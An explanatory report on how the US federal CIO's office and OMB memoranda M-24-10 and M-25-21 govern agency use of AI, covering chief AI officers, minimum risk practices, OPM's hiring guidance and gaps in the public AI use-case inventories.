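# US Federal Chief Information Officers and the Rules for Government Use of AI

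## The federal CIO's office, its leaders and its powers

The federal chief information officer (CIO) sets information technology policy for the United States government. The post is in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs federal agencies' spending and management. Since March 2024, OMB has issued binding rules on how agencies may use and buy artificial intelligence, which the Office of the Federal CIO drafts and administers. The rules apply to many kinds of software. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) mentions programs that detect invasive bullfrogs, chatbots for government services and tools that assess the risk of suicide among veterans.

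Clare Martorana and Greg Barbaccia led the office while these rules took shape. Martorana served under President Biden from 2021 to January 2025, and Barbaccia served under President Trump from January 2025 to 31 August 2026. In September 2026, reporters named Carter Farmer, CIO of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as the White House's choice to succeed Barbaccia.

### Where the office sits

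OMB prepares the president's budget and helps departments "implement the commitments and priorities of the President" (Donovan, 2017, *Cabinet Exit Memo*). Friedler and Selbst divide OMB into budget, management and legislative review arms. The Office of the Federal CIO is one of five offices in the management arm that Congress created by statute, all of which report to OMB's deputy director for management. Its older name is the Office of E-Government and Information Technology. OFCIO's *Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer* lists the laws behind the office, which go back to the 1990s. The two most important here are the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, which gave OMB oversight of agencies' technology spending, and the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA), which gave agency CIOs control over their agencies' technology investments.

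Agency CIOs answer to the heads of their own agencies, not to the federal CIO. Much of the federal CIO's influence comes from the office's part in reviewing budgets. Its desk officers, each of whom follows particular agencies, work with OMB's budget examiners to question agencies' technology requests, according to OMB's *2024 Impact Report* (2024). For fiscal 2027 the administration requested a record $75.7 billion for civilian agencies' technology, as Federal News Network's *Federal CIO Barbaccia leaving in August* reported. The federal CIO also became chair of the council of agency chief AI officers when OMB set it up.

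### How a memorandum binds an agency

An OMB memorandum is a numbered instruction from the OMB director to the heads of departments and agencies. M-25-21, for instance, is the 21st of fiscal year 2025. The federal CIO's office drafts the memoranda on technology, but the director signs them. Director Shalanda Young signed the first AI memorandum, M-24-10, and addressed it to every agency head under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Her successor, Russell Vought, signed its replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

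These instructions are mandatory within the executive branch, but they give no one outside it a legal claim. Young wrote that M-24-10 "does not create rights or obligations for the public," so a person who loses a benefit because of a faulty AI system cannot sue on the memorandum alone and must show that the agency broke another law. OMB did allow for possible lawsuits, and Young asked that the remaining provisions stay in force if a court blocked one of them.

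Under both M-24-10 and M-25-21, an agency must stop any covered use of AI that lacks the required safeguards until it has put them in place. Chief AI officers, whom each agency must name to promote AI and oversee its risks, enforce this within the agency. OMB's own leverage is mostly financial. The Clinger-Cohen Act lets the OMB director recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency, slow the release of technology funds that Congress has already appropriated, or bring in another body to run the agency's technology contracts. These are blunt tools for dealing with a missing impact assessment, and the whole arrangement depends on OMB's willingness to enforce its own rules.

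A new president can easily replace a memorandum because it is an instruction from one appointee to others, and the next director can withdraw it by issuing another. OMB took just under five months to move M-24-10 from published draft to final text. It published the draft on 1 November 2023, accepted written comments until 5 December, and issued the final text on 28 March 2024 with a reply to the comments, OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Trump ordered a revision on 23 January 2025, and Vought signed M-25-21 only 70 days later. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* describes M-25-21 as rescinding and replacing M-24-10.

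### What Congress requires and what presidents added

The legal rules for government use of AI start with Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term. It set principles for trustworthy government AI and required agencies to list their uses of AI. No president has rescinded the order, and Vought (2025) still cited it as an existing directive in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

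Congress passed the AI in Government Act later the same month. It required OMB to write guidance for agencies, with public input, that addressed bias and "any unintended consequences" of government AI. OMB had still not issued the guidance by 2022, when Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act. Congress also told OMB to draw on the principles in Order 13960 and put the inventory of AI uses into law.

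Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further than either statute by requiring each agency to name a chief AI officer and telling OMB to set minimum risk management practices (safeguards such as testing and impact assessment) for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 and signed Order 14179 three days later. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) explains that the new order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of American "global AI dominance." Order 14319, issued in July 2025, concerned ideological bias in the language models that agencies buy.

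| Requirement | Where it came from | Position after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB guidance to agencies on AI | AI in Government Act, repeated in the Advancing American AI Act | Still required by statute |
| A public compliance plan from each agency, every two years until 2036 | AI in Government Act | Still required by statute |
| An inventory of AI uses | Order 13960, then the Advancing American AI Act | Still required by statute |
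| A chief AI officer in each agency | Order 14110 | Order revoked; OMB kept the post in M-25-21 |
| Minimum risk management practices | Order 14110 | Order revoked; OMB kept a revised set in M-25-21 |

A president would therefore need an act of Congress to end all AI guidance for agencies or let them stop keeping inventories, but could abolish chief AI officers or the minimum practices with a new memorandum. The statutes also cover more agencies than the orders did. Orders 13960 and 14110 left out independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Congress used a wider definition of "agency," which Young relied on to bring those regulators under M-24-10.

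Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two administrations more striking than the changes. They attribute it to a practical need. An executive order states principles, but officials running a particular system need instructions, so somebody has to write guidance that connects the two. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House and so has some stake in its survival. But the table at least partly supports their point, since OMB kept two features that no statute required it to keep.

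The AI memoranda so far, with later dates from the White House's running list, are:

- **M-24-10** (28 March 2024): agency use of AI; rescinded in April 2025.
- **M-24-18** (24 September 2024, though OMB's website gives 3 October): buying AI; replaced in April 2025.
- **M-25-21** (3 April 2025): agency use of AI, in place of M-24-10.
- **M-25-22** (3 April 2025): buying AI, in place of M-24-18.
- **M-26-04** (11 December 2025): "unbiased AI" terms in contracts for language models; lapses after two years unless the director extends it.
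- **M-26-10** (31 March 2026): oversight of technology contracts generally, AI included.

### Clare Martorana

Martorana became federal CIO in March 2021. She had been CIO of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and before that had worked on a US Digital Service team at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Earlier in her career, she worked in online health information at companies including WebMD and Everyday Health.

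Her tenure began with cybersecurity rather than AI, as the government was recovering from the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which foreign hackers got into the systems of thousands of organizations through a supplier's software. Cybersecurity also came first among the four priorities in her letter opening the *2024 Impact Report*. The others were modernizing old systems, emerging technologies like AI, and better online services. She presented technology modernization as a bipartisan cause and wanted agencies and technologists involved in writing policy from the start.

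Martorana was confident about AI, writing that "We're setting the global standard for its use." She tied that standard to Biden's order and to responsible innovation, and she wanted AI to streamline operations and make services more personal. The report is the office's account of its own work, published as the administration was leaving, so it is better evidence of what Martorana wanted than of what agencies achieved. It does show where the effort went: a dedicated AI team, $70 million for carrying out M-24-10, and a training series that drew more than 14,000 registrations in 2024.

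Martorana chaired the new council of chief AI officers and led the office that produced M-24-10 and M-24-18, though legally the instructions in those memos came from Young. In her farewell, Martorana called modernization "a marathon, not a sprint" and predicted that the next team would run faster.

### Greg Barbaccia

Barbaccia had been an Army intelligence sergeant and an intelligence analyst before he left federal work in 2009. He spent ten years at the data-analysis company Palantir, then worked at a blockchain intelligence company and a financial technology company. He told the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, in *Inside the federal CIO's culture-first approach*, that he had expected a technical job and found that changing the culture was "a way more effective means of making change."

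In practice that meant he sent desk officers to meet agencies in person and visited five agencies in one week himself. "I work for the [agency] CIOs," he said. He wanted agencies to buy commercial technology by default instead of building their own, and he planned to enforce the FITARA rule that agency CIOs approve technology projects. He also began quarterly meetings with Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services about contracts across the government.

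Barbaccia thought the government had been too slow to adopt AI. When OMB released M-25-21 and M-25-22, he blamed a "widening gap" in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). He and the OMB director divided their roles as they had been divided under Martorana. Vought, the director, signed M-25-21 and M-26-04, while Barbaccia promoted the policy, ran the office responsible for it and oversaw the updated inventory of AI uses. In July 2025, Barbaccia also became the first federal chief AI officer.

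Barbaccia's most contested argument was that AI could help make up for lost staff. More than 322,000 people left the government between Trump's inauguration and November 2025, and limited hiring left a net loss of nearly 220,000. The main occupational group for technology staff lost over 14,600. Barbaccia said in mid-2025 that AI would be key to covering the shortages, and in January 2026 he repeated that its purpose was "to free up human bandwidth to be deployed otherwise." Asked whether losing so many technologists had been a mistake, he conceded "quite a bit of disruption" but said there had been no major system disruptions.

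The case has some merit, since if software takes over repetitive work, the remaining staff can spend their time on cases that need judgment. But somebody still has to check the software, and the cuts also removed people who could do that. In October 2026, a technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Barbaccia's evidence does not settle this, because a system can stay up all year while nobody has time to catch its wrong answers. AI makes up for lost staff only where it saves more hours than proper checking takes, and that will vary greatly by use.

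In February 2026 Barbaccia took on another post, as acting director of Technology Transformation Services at the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs shared services and much of the government's buying. GSA also made him senior advisor to its administrator, according to its *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. The *2024 Impact Report* had described the federal CIO's office as setting policy and GSA as supplying shared services and standards. Barbaccia now had a leading role in both organizations. This could speed up coordination, as GSA argued, but it also reduced the separation between the office that wrote technology policy and a unit that had to follow it.

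Barbaccia told agency CIOs in an email that his last day would be 31 August 2026. In *Federal CIO Greg Barbaccia leaving government*, Mitchell cited an unnamed government CIO as saying that Barbaccia's deputy, Thomas Flagg, a former CIO of the Education Department, would become acting federal CIO by default. On 31 July, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that he would return to Palantir, which sells software to federal agencies. He rejoined the company at the end of August.

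### Carter Farmer and the AI portfolio

As of early December 2026, neither OMB nor the White House appears to have announced that Farmer has taken office. *EPA CIO Carter Farmer picked to be the new federal CIO* (Will and Alder, 2026) reported his selection on 30 September, citing several unnamed sources, and OMB did not immediately respond to the reporters. EPA had advertised Farmer's job two days earlier, and Barbaccia said on the record that he was "thrilled to hear" Farmer would be the next federal CIO. The post needs no Senate confirmation, so no hearing or vote would mark the start of his tenure.

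Farmer, who joined EPA in May 2025 and previously worked at the US Institute of Peace, sounds more cautious about AI than Barbaccia. In 2025 he warned against treating it as the answer to any problem, and said people "jump in there without asking the right questions first." He wants staff to have AI tools, partly because those without them may turn to public ones, and he wants experts to review the tools' output. He has also told agencies to reuse each other's work and to consider older AI models where those are good enough. Expert review works only if agencies still have the experts, a problem similar to the Agriculture Department's.

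In October 2026 the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton's assignment covers AI as a national issue, while the federal CIO runs the standing rules for the AI that agencies use and buy.

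## Chief AI officers and the safeguards they apply

OMB writes the safeguards for government AI, but each agency decides which of its own systems need them. The agency's chief AI officer (CAIO) oversees those decisions.

### The officer, the board and the council

Young gave agencies 60 days from 28 March 2024 to name a CAIO, and Vought gave them 60 days from 3 April 2025 to keep or replace that person. In CFO Act agencies, the large agencies that must by law have a chief financial officer, the CAIO must hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. Young required smaller agencies to appoint someone at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, and Vought lowered the minimum to GS-14. An agency may give the job to an existing official, such as its CIO, who has significant expertise in AI. Young also required that AI, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general," be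 a primary part of the role at large agencies. Vought dropped that requirement, which makes it easier for an agency to treat the post as a second title for a busy CIO.

Young's memo, M-24-10, listed 21 duties for CAIOs, while Vought's, M-25-21, lists ten. Under both, CAIOs advise the agency head, keep the inventory of AI uses and oversee compliance. M-24-10 also required them to manage a program for AI risks and promote equity in the agency's AI governance. Under M-25-21, their job on risk is mainly to see that the agency has processes for identifying high-impact uses, reviewing them independently and tracking them centrally.

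CFO Act agencies also need an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent, with the CAIO as vice-chair. Its members come from offices such as cybersecurity, budget, privacy and civil rights. Young told the chair and vice-chair not to delegate their roles and required the full board to meet at least twice a year, but M-25-21 has neither rule. The CAIOs of these agencies also sit on the government-wide council, which develops shared templates and technical resources. Vought set the council to expire after five years unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

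A bigger change is that agencies must now let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risks of an AI use. Vought encouraged agencies to choose officials responsible for the results of the program concerned. These officials know the work and can act quickly, but they also have a reason to want the system running. Under M-24-10, only the CAIO could decide that a use on OMB's list of risky purposes did not need the safeguards, and the CAIO could not delegate that decision. Under M-25-21, another official can make the decision and notify the CAIO in writing, though the CAIO may reverse it at any time.

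The deadlines changed order too. Young required the safeguards by 1 December 2024, almost four months before large agencies had to publish strategies for adopting AI. Vought required the strategies within 180 days and gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the safeguards.

### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose an agency wants software that reads résumés and flags applicants who seem to lack a job's minimum qualifications. M-25-21 covers the tool if it learns from data, however simple the model, but not if it only follows rules that people wrote.

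Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, such as a system for military command or intelligence work, because other policies govern such systems. Intelligence agencies also do not have to apply the safeguards to their other AI, although both directors encouraged them to do so.

For the résumé tool, the agency must determine whether the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's access to employment, among other things. Neither Young nor Vought defined "principal basis," but both wrote "a" rather than "the," so a decision can presumably have more than one. Vought added that a use may be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight."

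The agency also checks the tool against 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification in public places, and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. An official who believes the résumé tool does not meet the definition of high-impact must submit that determination to the CAIO in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. M-25-21 is unclear about whether OMB sees every determination. In the body of the memo, CAIOs provide them "upon request," but in the table of deadlines at the end, agencies report them to OMB directly.

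Without such a determination, the agency has to apply seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment and plan for its risks. An agency without access to the vendor's code or data can submit sample résumés and study the results.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment before deployment.
3. Monitor the tool in use for poor performance and for possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
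4. Train the staff who use it to interpret its output.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Most of the paperwork is in the impact assessment. The agency compares the tool's expected benefits with its existing process, describes the data behind the tool, and records the tool's costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. An internal reviewer who did not help develop the tool then notes any gaps. The official accepting the risk must see those comments before signing, but the reviewer has no veto. M-25-21 has no equivalent to Young's earlier, stricter test, under which agencies should not use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh the risks."

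The agency has two ways to go ahead without all seven practices. One is to run a pilot of limited scale and duration, if the CAIO certifies it. The agency must let people opt in or out where possible, and must still apply the practices where practicable. Vought set no numerical limit on scale or duration. The pilot exemption is new, since Young exempted controlled tests and the evaluation of possible purchases but not use under real conditions.

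The CAIO can also personally waive one or more practices for a specific use. To do so, the CAIO must find in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid. Saving time on recruitment would not seem to meet either test. If the résumé tool has no valid exemption and does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

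### What changed in the text

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with extra practices for the first | High-impact AI, with one set of practices |
| When the presumption applies | AI would "control or significantly influence" a listed outcome | AI "serves as a principal basis" for a listed decision or action |
| Who can rebut it | The CAIO only, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the CAIO in writing |
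| Notice to people harmed | Required for adverse decisions | Dropped |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped, apart from pilots |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, reduce them and keep monitoring | General monitoring, including for violations of civil rights law |
| Elections and education | On the presumed lists | Off the list |
| Testing, impact assessment and appeals | Required, with appeals for rights-impacting uses | Required, with appeals for all high-impact uses when appropriate |
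| Non-compliant AI | Stop using it | Stop using it |

The change to the presumption may make the list much less binding. Under M-24-10, a résumé tool that significantly influenced hiring was automatically on the list, and the CAIO had to justify taking it off. M-25-21 makes the "principal basis" test part of the presumption itself, so an agency that thinks its tool fails the test can argue that the presumption never applied.

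Dropping notice also weakens the appeals that Vought kept. People who do not know that software contributed to a decision can still contest the result, but they have little reason to ask for a check of the software. However, M-25-21 extends appeals to uses that affect safety, where Young had not required them. Education loses some protection, because an agency no longer has to presume that a system deciding who gets into a federal education program is high-impact AI, though the system could still meet the definition.

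Friedler and Selbst make the fullest case for continuity, noting that the definition of AI, the CAIOs, the public reporting and the rule that agencies must comply or stop all survived a change of president. By their count, M-24-10 has about 14,700 words and M-25-21 about 9,700, roughly a third fewer, and they find it hard to tell which cuts were policy and which were editing. Young was writing the first instructions of this kind and may have had to explain things that agencies knew a year later. Friedler and Selbst also suggest more ordinary reasons for keeping so much, including staff who had served in earlier administrations and the work of putting a new document through public comment.

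Friedler and Selbst also criticize the replacement for M-24-10, which Friedler had worked on. They see the loss of notice and opt-outs as a move away from individual rights, and they think the weaker language on discrimination was probably deliberate because the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared. Young had told agencies to reduce harmful disparities whether or not they were illegal. Vought asked for "appropriate mitigations," which Friedler and Selbst say leaves officials room to do little. The administration has also rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be illegal discrimination if it falls harder on one group. Biased software often causes harm in this way, so a safeguard that covers only illegal discrimination may miss much of that harm.

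The structure did largely survive, as the table bears out. What a rejected job applicant can expect from it has changed a good deal.

### How much should agencies decide?

Critics object that agencies can avoid the safeguards by interpreting "principal basis" for themselves. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said agencies have often concluded that a tool is not high-impact if it does not directly make the decision. A tool can therefore strongly affect the outcome without undergoing any of the required testing. Protection may also be uneven, since two agencies can reach opposite conclusions about similar software.

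OMB has to write rules for very different agencies. Friedler and Selbst argue that the federal CIO's office could not supervise thousands of uses itself, and that medical staff, for example, are better placed to judge medical AI. They think OMB should set procedures it can check and leave the details to people who know the field.

Canada limits discretion in another way. Its agencies answer a standard questionnaire that produces a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter requirements and a more senior sign-off. At the highest risk level, the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must give approval. Friedler and Selbst note one drawback: agencies can offset one kind of risk against another to get a lower score.

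The argument from expertise is persuasive on how to test a tool, since a hospital system and a hiring system need different tests. It is weaker on whether to test at all, because the experts who run a program are not neutral about their own workload. OMB could also define "principal basis" more tightly without writing separate rules for every agency.

### The personnel office's reading of the hiring rules

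In a memorandum of 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), urged agencies to adopt AI throughout recruitment. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr also said that personnel employees have little incentive to try AI, because they risk being accused of misuse while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring.

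OPM considers four uses of AI in hiring generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate. This classification seems fairly easy to defend for drafting, because an official must validate the draft before use, and for aggregate analysis, because no individual's job depends on it. It is harder to defend for supporting the evaluation of applicants, since that includes screening résumés and summarizing candidates.

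OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official has supplied the justification for the decision, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. OPM applies the same reasoning even to tools that score and rank candidates, provided that, among other conditions, an official reviews and certifies the results.

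OPM bases this on a footnote in which Vought allowed that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. Some of his other statements appear at first to conflict with OPM's position. He wrote that human oversight does not settle whether a use is high-impact, and he counted among the risks of AI those that arise when it "merely informs" a decision. OPM concedes that oversight alone does not exempt a use, and it tells agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials ratify the output without reading the underlying record or merely restate the AI's rationale for rejecting someone.

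OPM's reading is compatible with M-25-21 as long as the independent review really happens. The official is supposed to consider the entire application, and the agency must ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents alone. Doing all that for every applicant would use up much of the time the tool saves. OPM also wants agencies to check samples of the output until its accuracy can "support the official's reliance," which suggests that OPM expects officials to rely on the tool to some extent.

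People also tend to trust automated suggestions and stop looking for contrary evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Young used the term and required agencies to train staff against the bias, but Vought dropped the term. A summary that leaves out a relevant job could mislead an official who sincerely believes the decision was independent. Pre-deployment testing and ongoing monitoring would help catch such errors, but they are among the practices the agency can skip once it decides the use is not high-impact.

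OPM still requires agencies to verify, before deployment and periodically afterward, that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly, meet accessibility rules and leave an auditable record. Applicants keep any existing right to have an adverse eligibility decision reconsidered. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but called support for evaluating applicants its "most striking example" of a consequential use without the minimum practices.

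Anex-Ries's argument is more convincing for tools that recommend rejecting someone, but OPM's position is reasonable for a tool that only finds the relevant lines in a résumé and links to them. Both point out that a high-impact label does not ban either kind of tool. The label requires some testing and documentation, which an agency should probably do anyway if it plans to use the same tool on thousands of applicants.

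### Who will do the reviewing?

OPM's approach also assumes that agencies have people with time to read. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts. Will reported that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and "then report back to us," with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a strong risk framework. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the CIO of Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favor of keeping humans in the loop.

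Rojas was talking about networks and security tools, so the remark is not evidence that anyone is approving job applications without reviewing them. Continuous monitoring may be a sensible substitute for approving each action on a network, where software can act faster than a person can read. But it would not satisfy OPM's conditions for hiring, which depend on an official's own judgment of each applicant. A personnel office without enough staff to make those judgments would have to treat its tool as high-impact, which would require trained operators, an independent reviewer and someone to hear appeals.

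## The public inventories of agency AI uses

Outsiders can see how an agency has classified its AI mainly through its AI use-case inventory, the list of AI uses that most agencies must send to OMB and publish at least once a year. Agencies describe their own systems, so the quality of the lists depends on how well agency staff fill them in.

### How an inventory is made

Congress requires the inventories, but OMB decides each year what goes into them. Its two most recent instructions are *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) and *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). Both define a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Because agencies list scenarios rather than products, one chatbot can appear several times.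 They list systems in development, pilots and working systems, and must report a use as retired in the year after they drop it. Agencies should include a use if they are unsure whether it belongs in the inventory.

For the 2025 inventory, agencies submitted their entries to OMB by 22 December 2025 and had to post a spreadsheet on their own websites by 28 January 2026. FedScoop reported that the original deadlines were 4 November and 2 December, but the 43-day government shutdown delayed both. The Office of the Federal CIO then combined the posted files into one dataset and released it in April on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

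Each entry gives the system's name, stage of development, purpose and outputs, and whether the agency considers it high-impact. For more mature systems, agencies also report the vendor, the training data and any use of personal information. For the riskiest uses, they answer further questions about safeguards. OMB cut the number of these questions from 13 in 2024 to nine in 2025.

| Subject of the question | 2024 | 2025 |
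|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact, once fully deployed |
| Testing | In real-world conditions | Before deployment |
| Impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, appeals | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback | From affected groups | From users and the public |
| Operator training and fail-safes | No | Yes |
| Notice to people who deal with the AI | Yes | No |
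| Opting out in favor of a human | Yes | No |
| Disparities between demographic groups | Yes | No |
| Whether the AI can act without direct human involvement | Yes | No |

The core questions remained, and most of the missing questions concern protections that Vought removed or weakened in M-25-21. The first row may matter more, because an agency piloting a high-impact system on real people in 2025 did not have to answer any of the safeguard questions.

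### What agencies can leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not submit inventories. In 2024, OMB required the Defense Department to report totals for its AI uses, but the 2025 instructions do not repeat that requirement. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. The inventories also miss any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a Brookings study by Valerie Wirtschafter.

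An agency can report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public if disclosure would conflict with the law, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold information to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

In 2025 OMB also let agencies report 20 common uses of commercial products in bulk. These include drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code and unlocking phones with facial recognition. Unless a use is high-impact, an agency only has to certify that it exists. This spares agencies paperwork, but the headline count leaves out much of the AI that federal employees use every day. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of CFO Act agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000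 or more employees. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes estimated license numbers with its bulk list, which OMB did not require.

### What agencies reported for 2025

OMB published the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings counts only 41 agencies that listed uses. The other 15 may have told OMB that they had no AI, or only common commercial products, to report.

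Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), but that figure is probably too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally built from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots, for a total of 1,480. The higher figure equals that total plus the 338 entries that list no stage.

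Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of them, including a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has the largest inventory, with 447 uses, but labeled only two high-impact. The two departments do different work, and HHS does a lot of research, but such a large gap suggests they also read the definition of high-impact differently.

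The Administration for Children and Families, an HHS agency, listed two tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity programs.

### How fast is government AI growing?

Reports of the 2025 increase in disclosed AI uses differ because they used different baselines. Government Executive reported a 105% increase, from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported nearly 70%. The lower figure fits OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies as of 23 January 2025. Agencies' submissions had been due on 16 December, and OMB added updates as they came in, so 1,757 is probably an early, incomplete tally. The 70% figure is the better one. Agencies had reported 710 uses in 2023.

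Even 70% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. Spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much, and attributed the jump to more comprehensive reporting, including of research projects.

OMB's instructions help explain this. In 2024 OMB excluded research and development, which it defined to include work to "devise new applications," unless the AI was already influencing decisions about people or had an approved path into operations. In 2025 it told agencies to include research meant to develop particular AI applications for their own use. A NASA project to build such an application could therefore be exempt in 2024 and reportable in 2025 without having changed. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth to about 51%.

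The count could also be too low, because agencies report many new chatbot uses in bulk, which keeps them off the main list. The list is also inconsistent. Brookings found that some agencies entered statistical programming languages such as R as separate AI uses, while others did not.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, looked more closely at a smaller group of 11 agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Their total AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO confirmed with the agencies which uses were generative, so the ninefold increase is fairly good evidence of a real shift toward the technology. But 159 of the 282 were still at the idea, purchasing or development stage. Officials at NASA and the Energy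 Department reported fewer uses in 2024 because of the research definition, and the overall total might have risen further otherwise.

### Uses that never reached the list

Auditors have found errors and gaps in the inventories since the early editions. In an earlier review of 23 large civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 of them add missing information to their inventories and bring the data into line with the guidance.

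The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventories for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. It had an internal list of 21 uses for 2024, but officials told GAO that as of March 2025 they had retired, paused or never deployed each of them, FedScoop reported. SBA published an inventory in March 2026, about two months late, with seven uses in early development. In May, GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* recommended policies to ensure the agency reports every year.

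SBA's inspector general then found that the new inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency also had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board.

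SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included improving how it collects AI uses and identifies high-impact ones. Its deputy CIO, Douglas Robertson, acknowledged that the agency had not met every OMB requirement and said it was working on the necessary structures. Managers had told the inspector general that they spent the past year on basic infrastructure. That is a reasonable priority for an agency with old systems, but it does not explain why its list of seven uses omitted a fraud model that the agency was running. An audit revealed the omission, which someone reading only the public inventory would have had no reason to suspect.

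### Did agencies meet the April deadline?

OMB released the combined inventory 11 days after the 3 April deadline for documenting the safeguards. AI Analytics sorted the agencies' answers for all 445 high-impact uses as follows.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
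| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeals | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Feedback from users and the public | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

About 71% of the answers are blank, but this is not the failure rate, because OMB required answers only for fully deployed uses and many blanks may belong to pilots or systems still in development. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, which is a better denominator, and still found that over 85% lacked some required information. It counted "in progress" as missing if the system was already running. That seems fair, because under M-25-21 an agency should not have been running such a system after 3 April without a waiver or a valid exemption.

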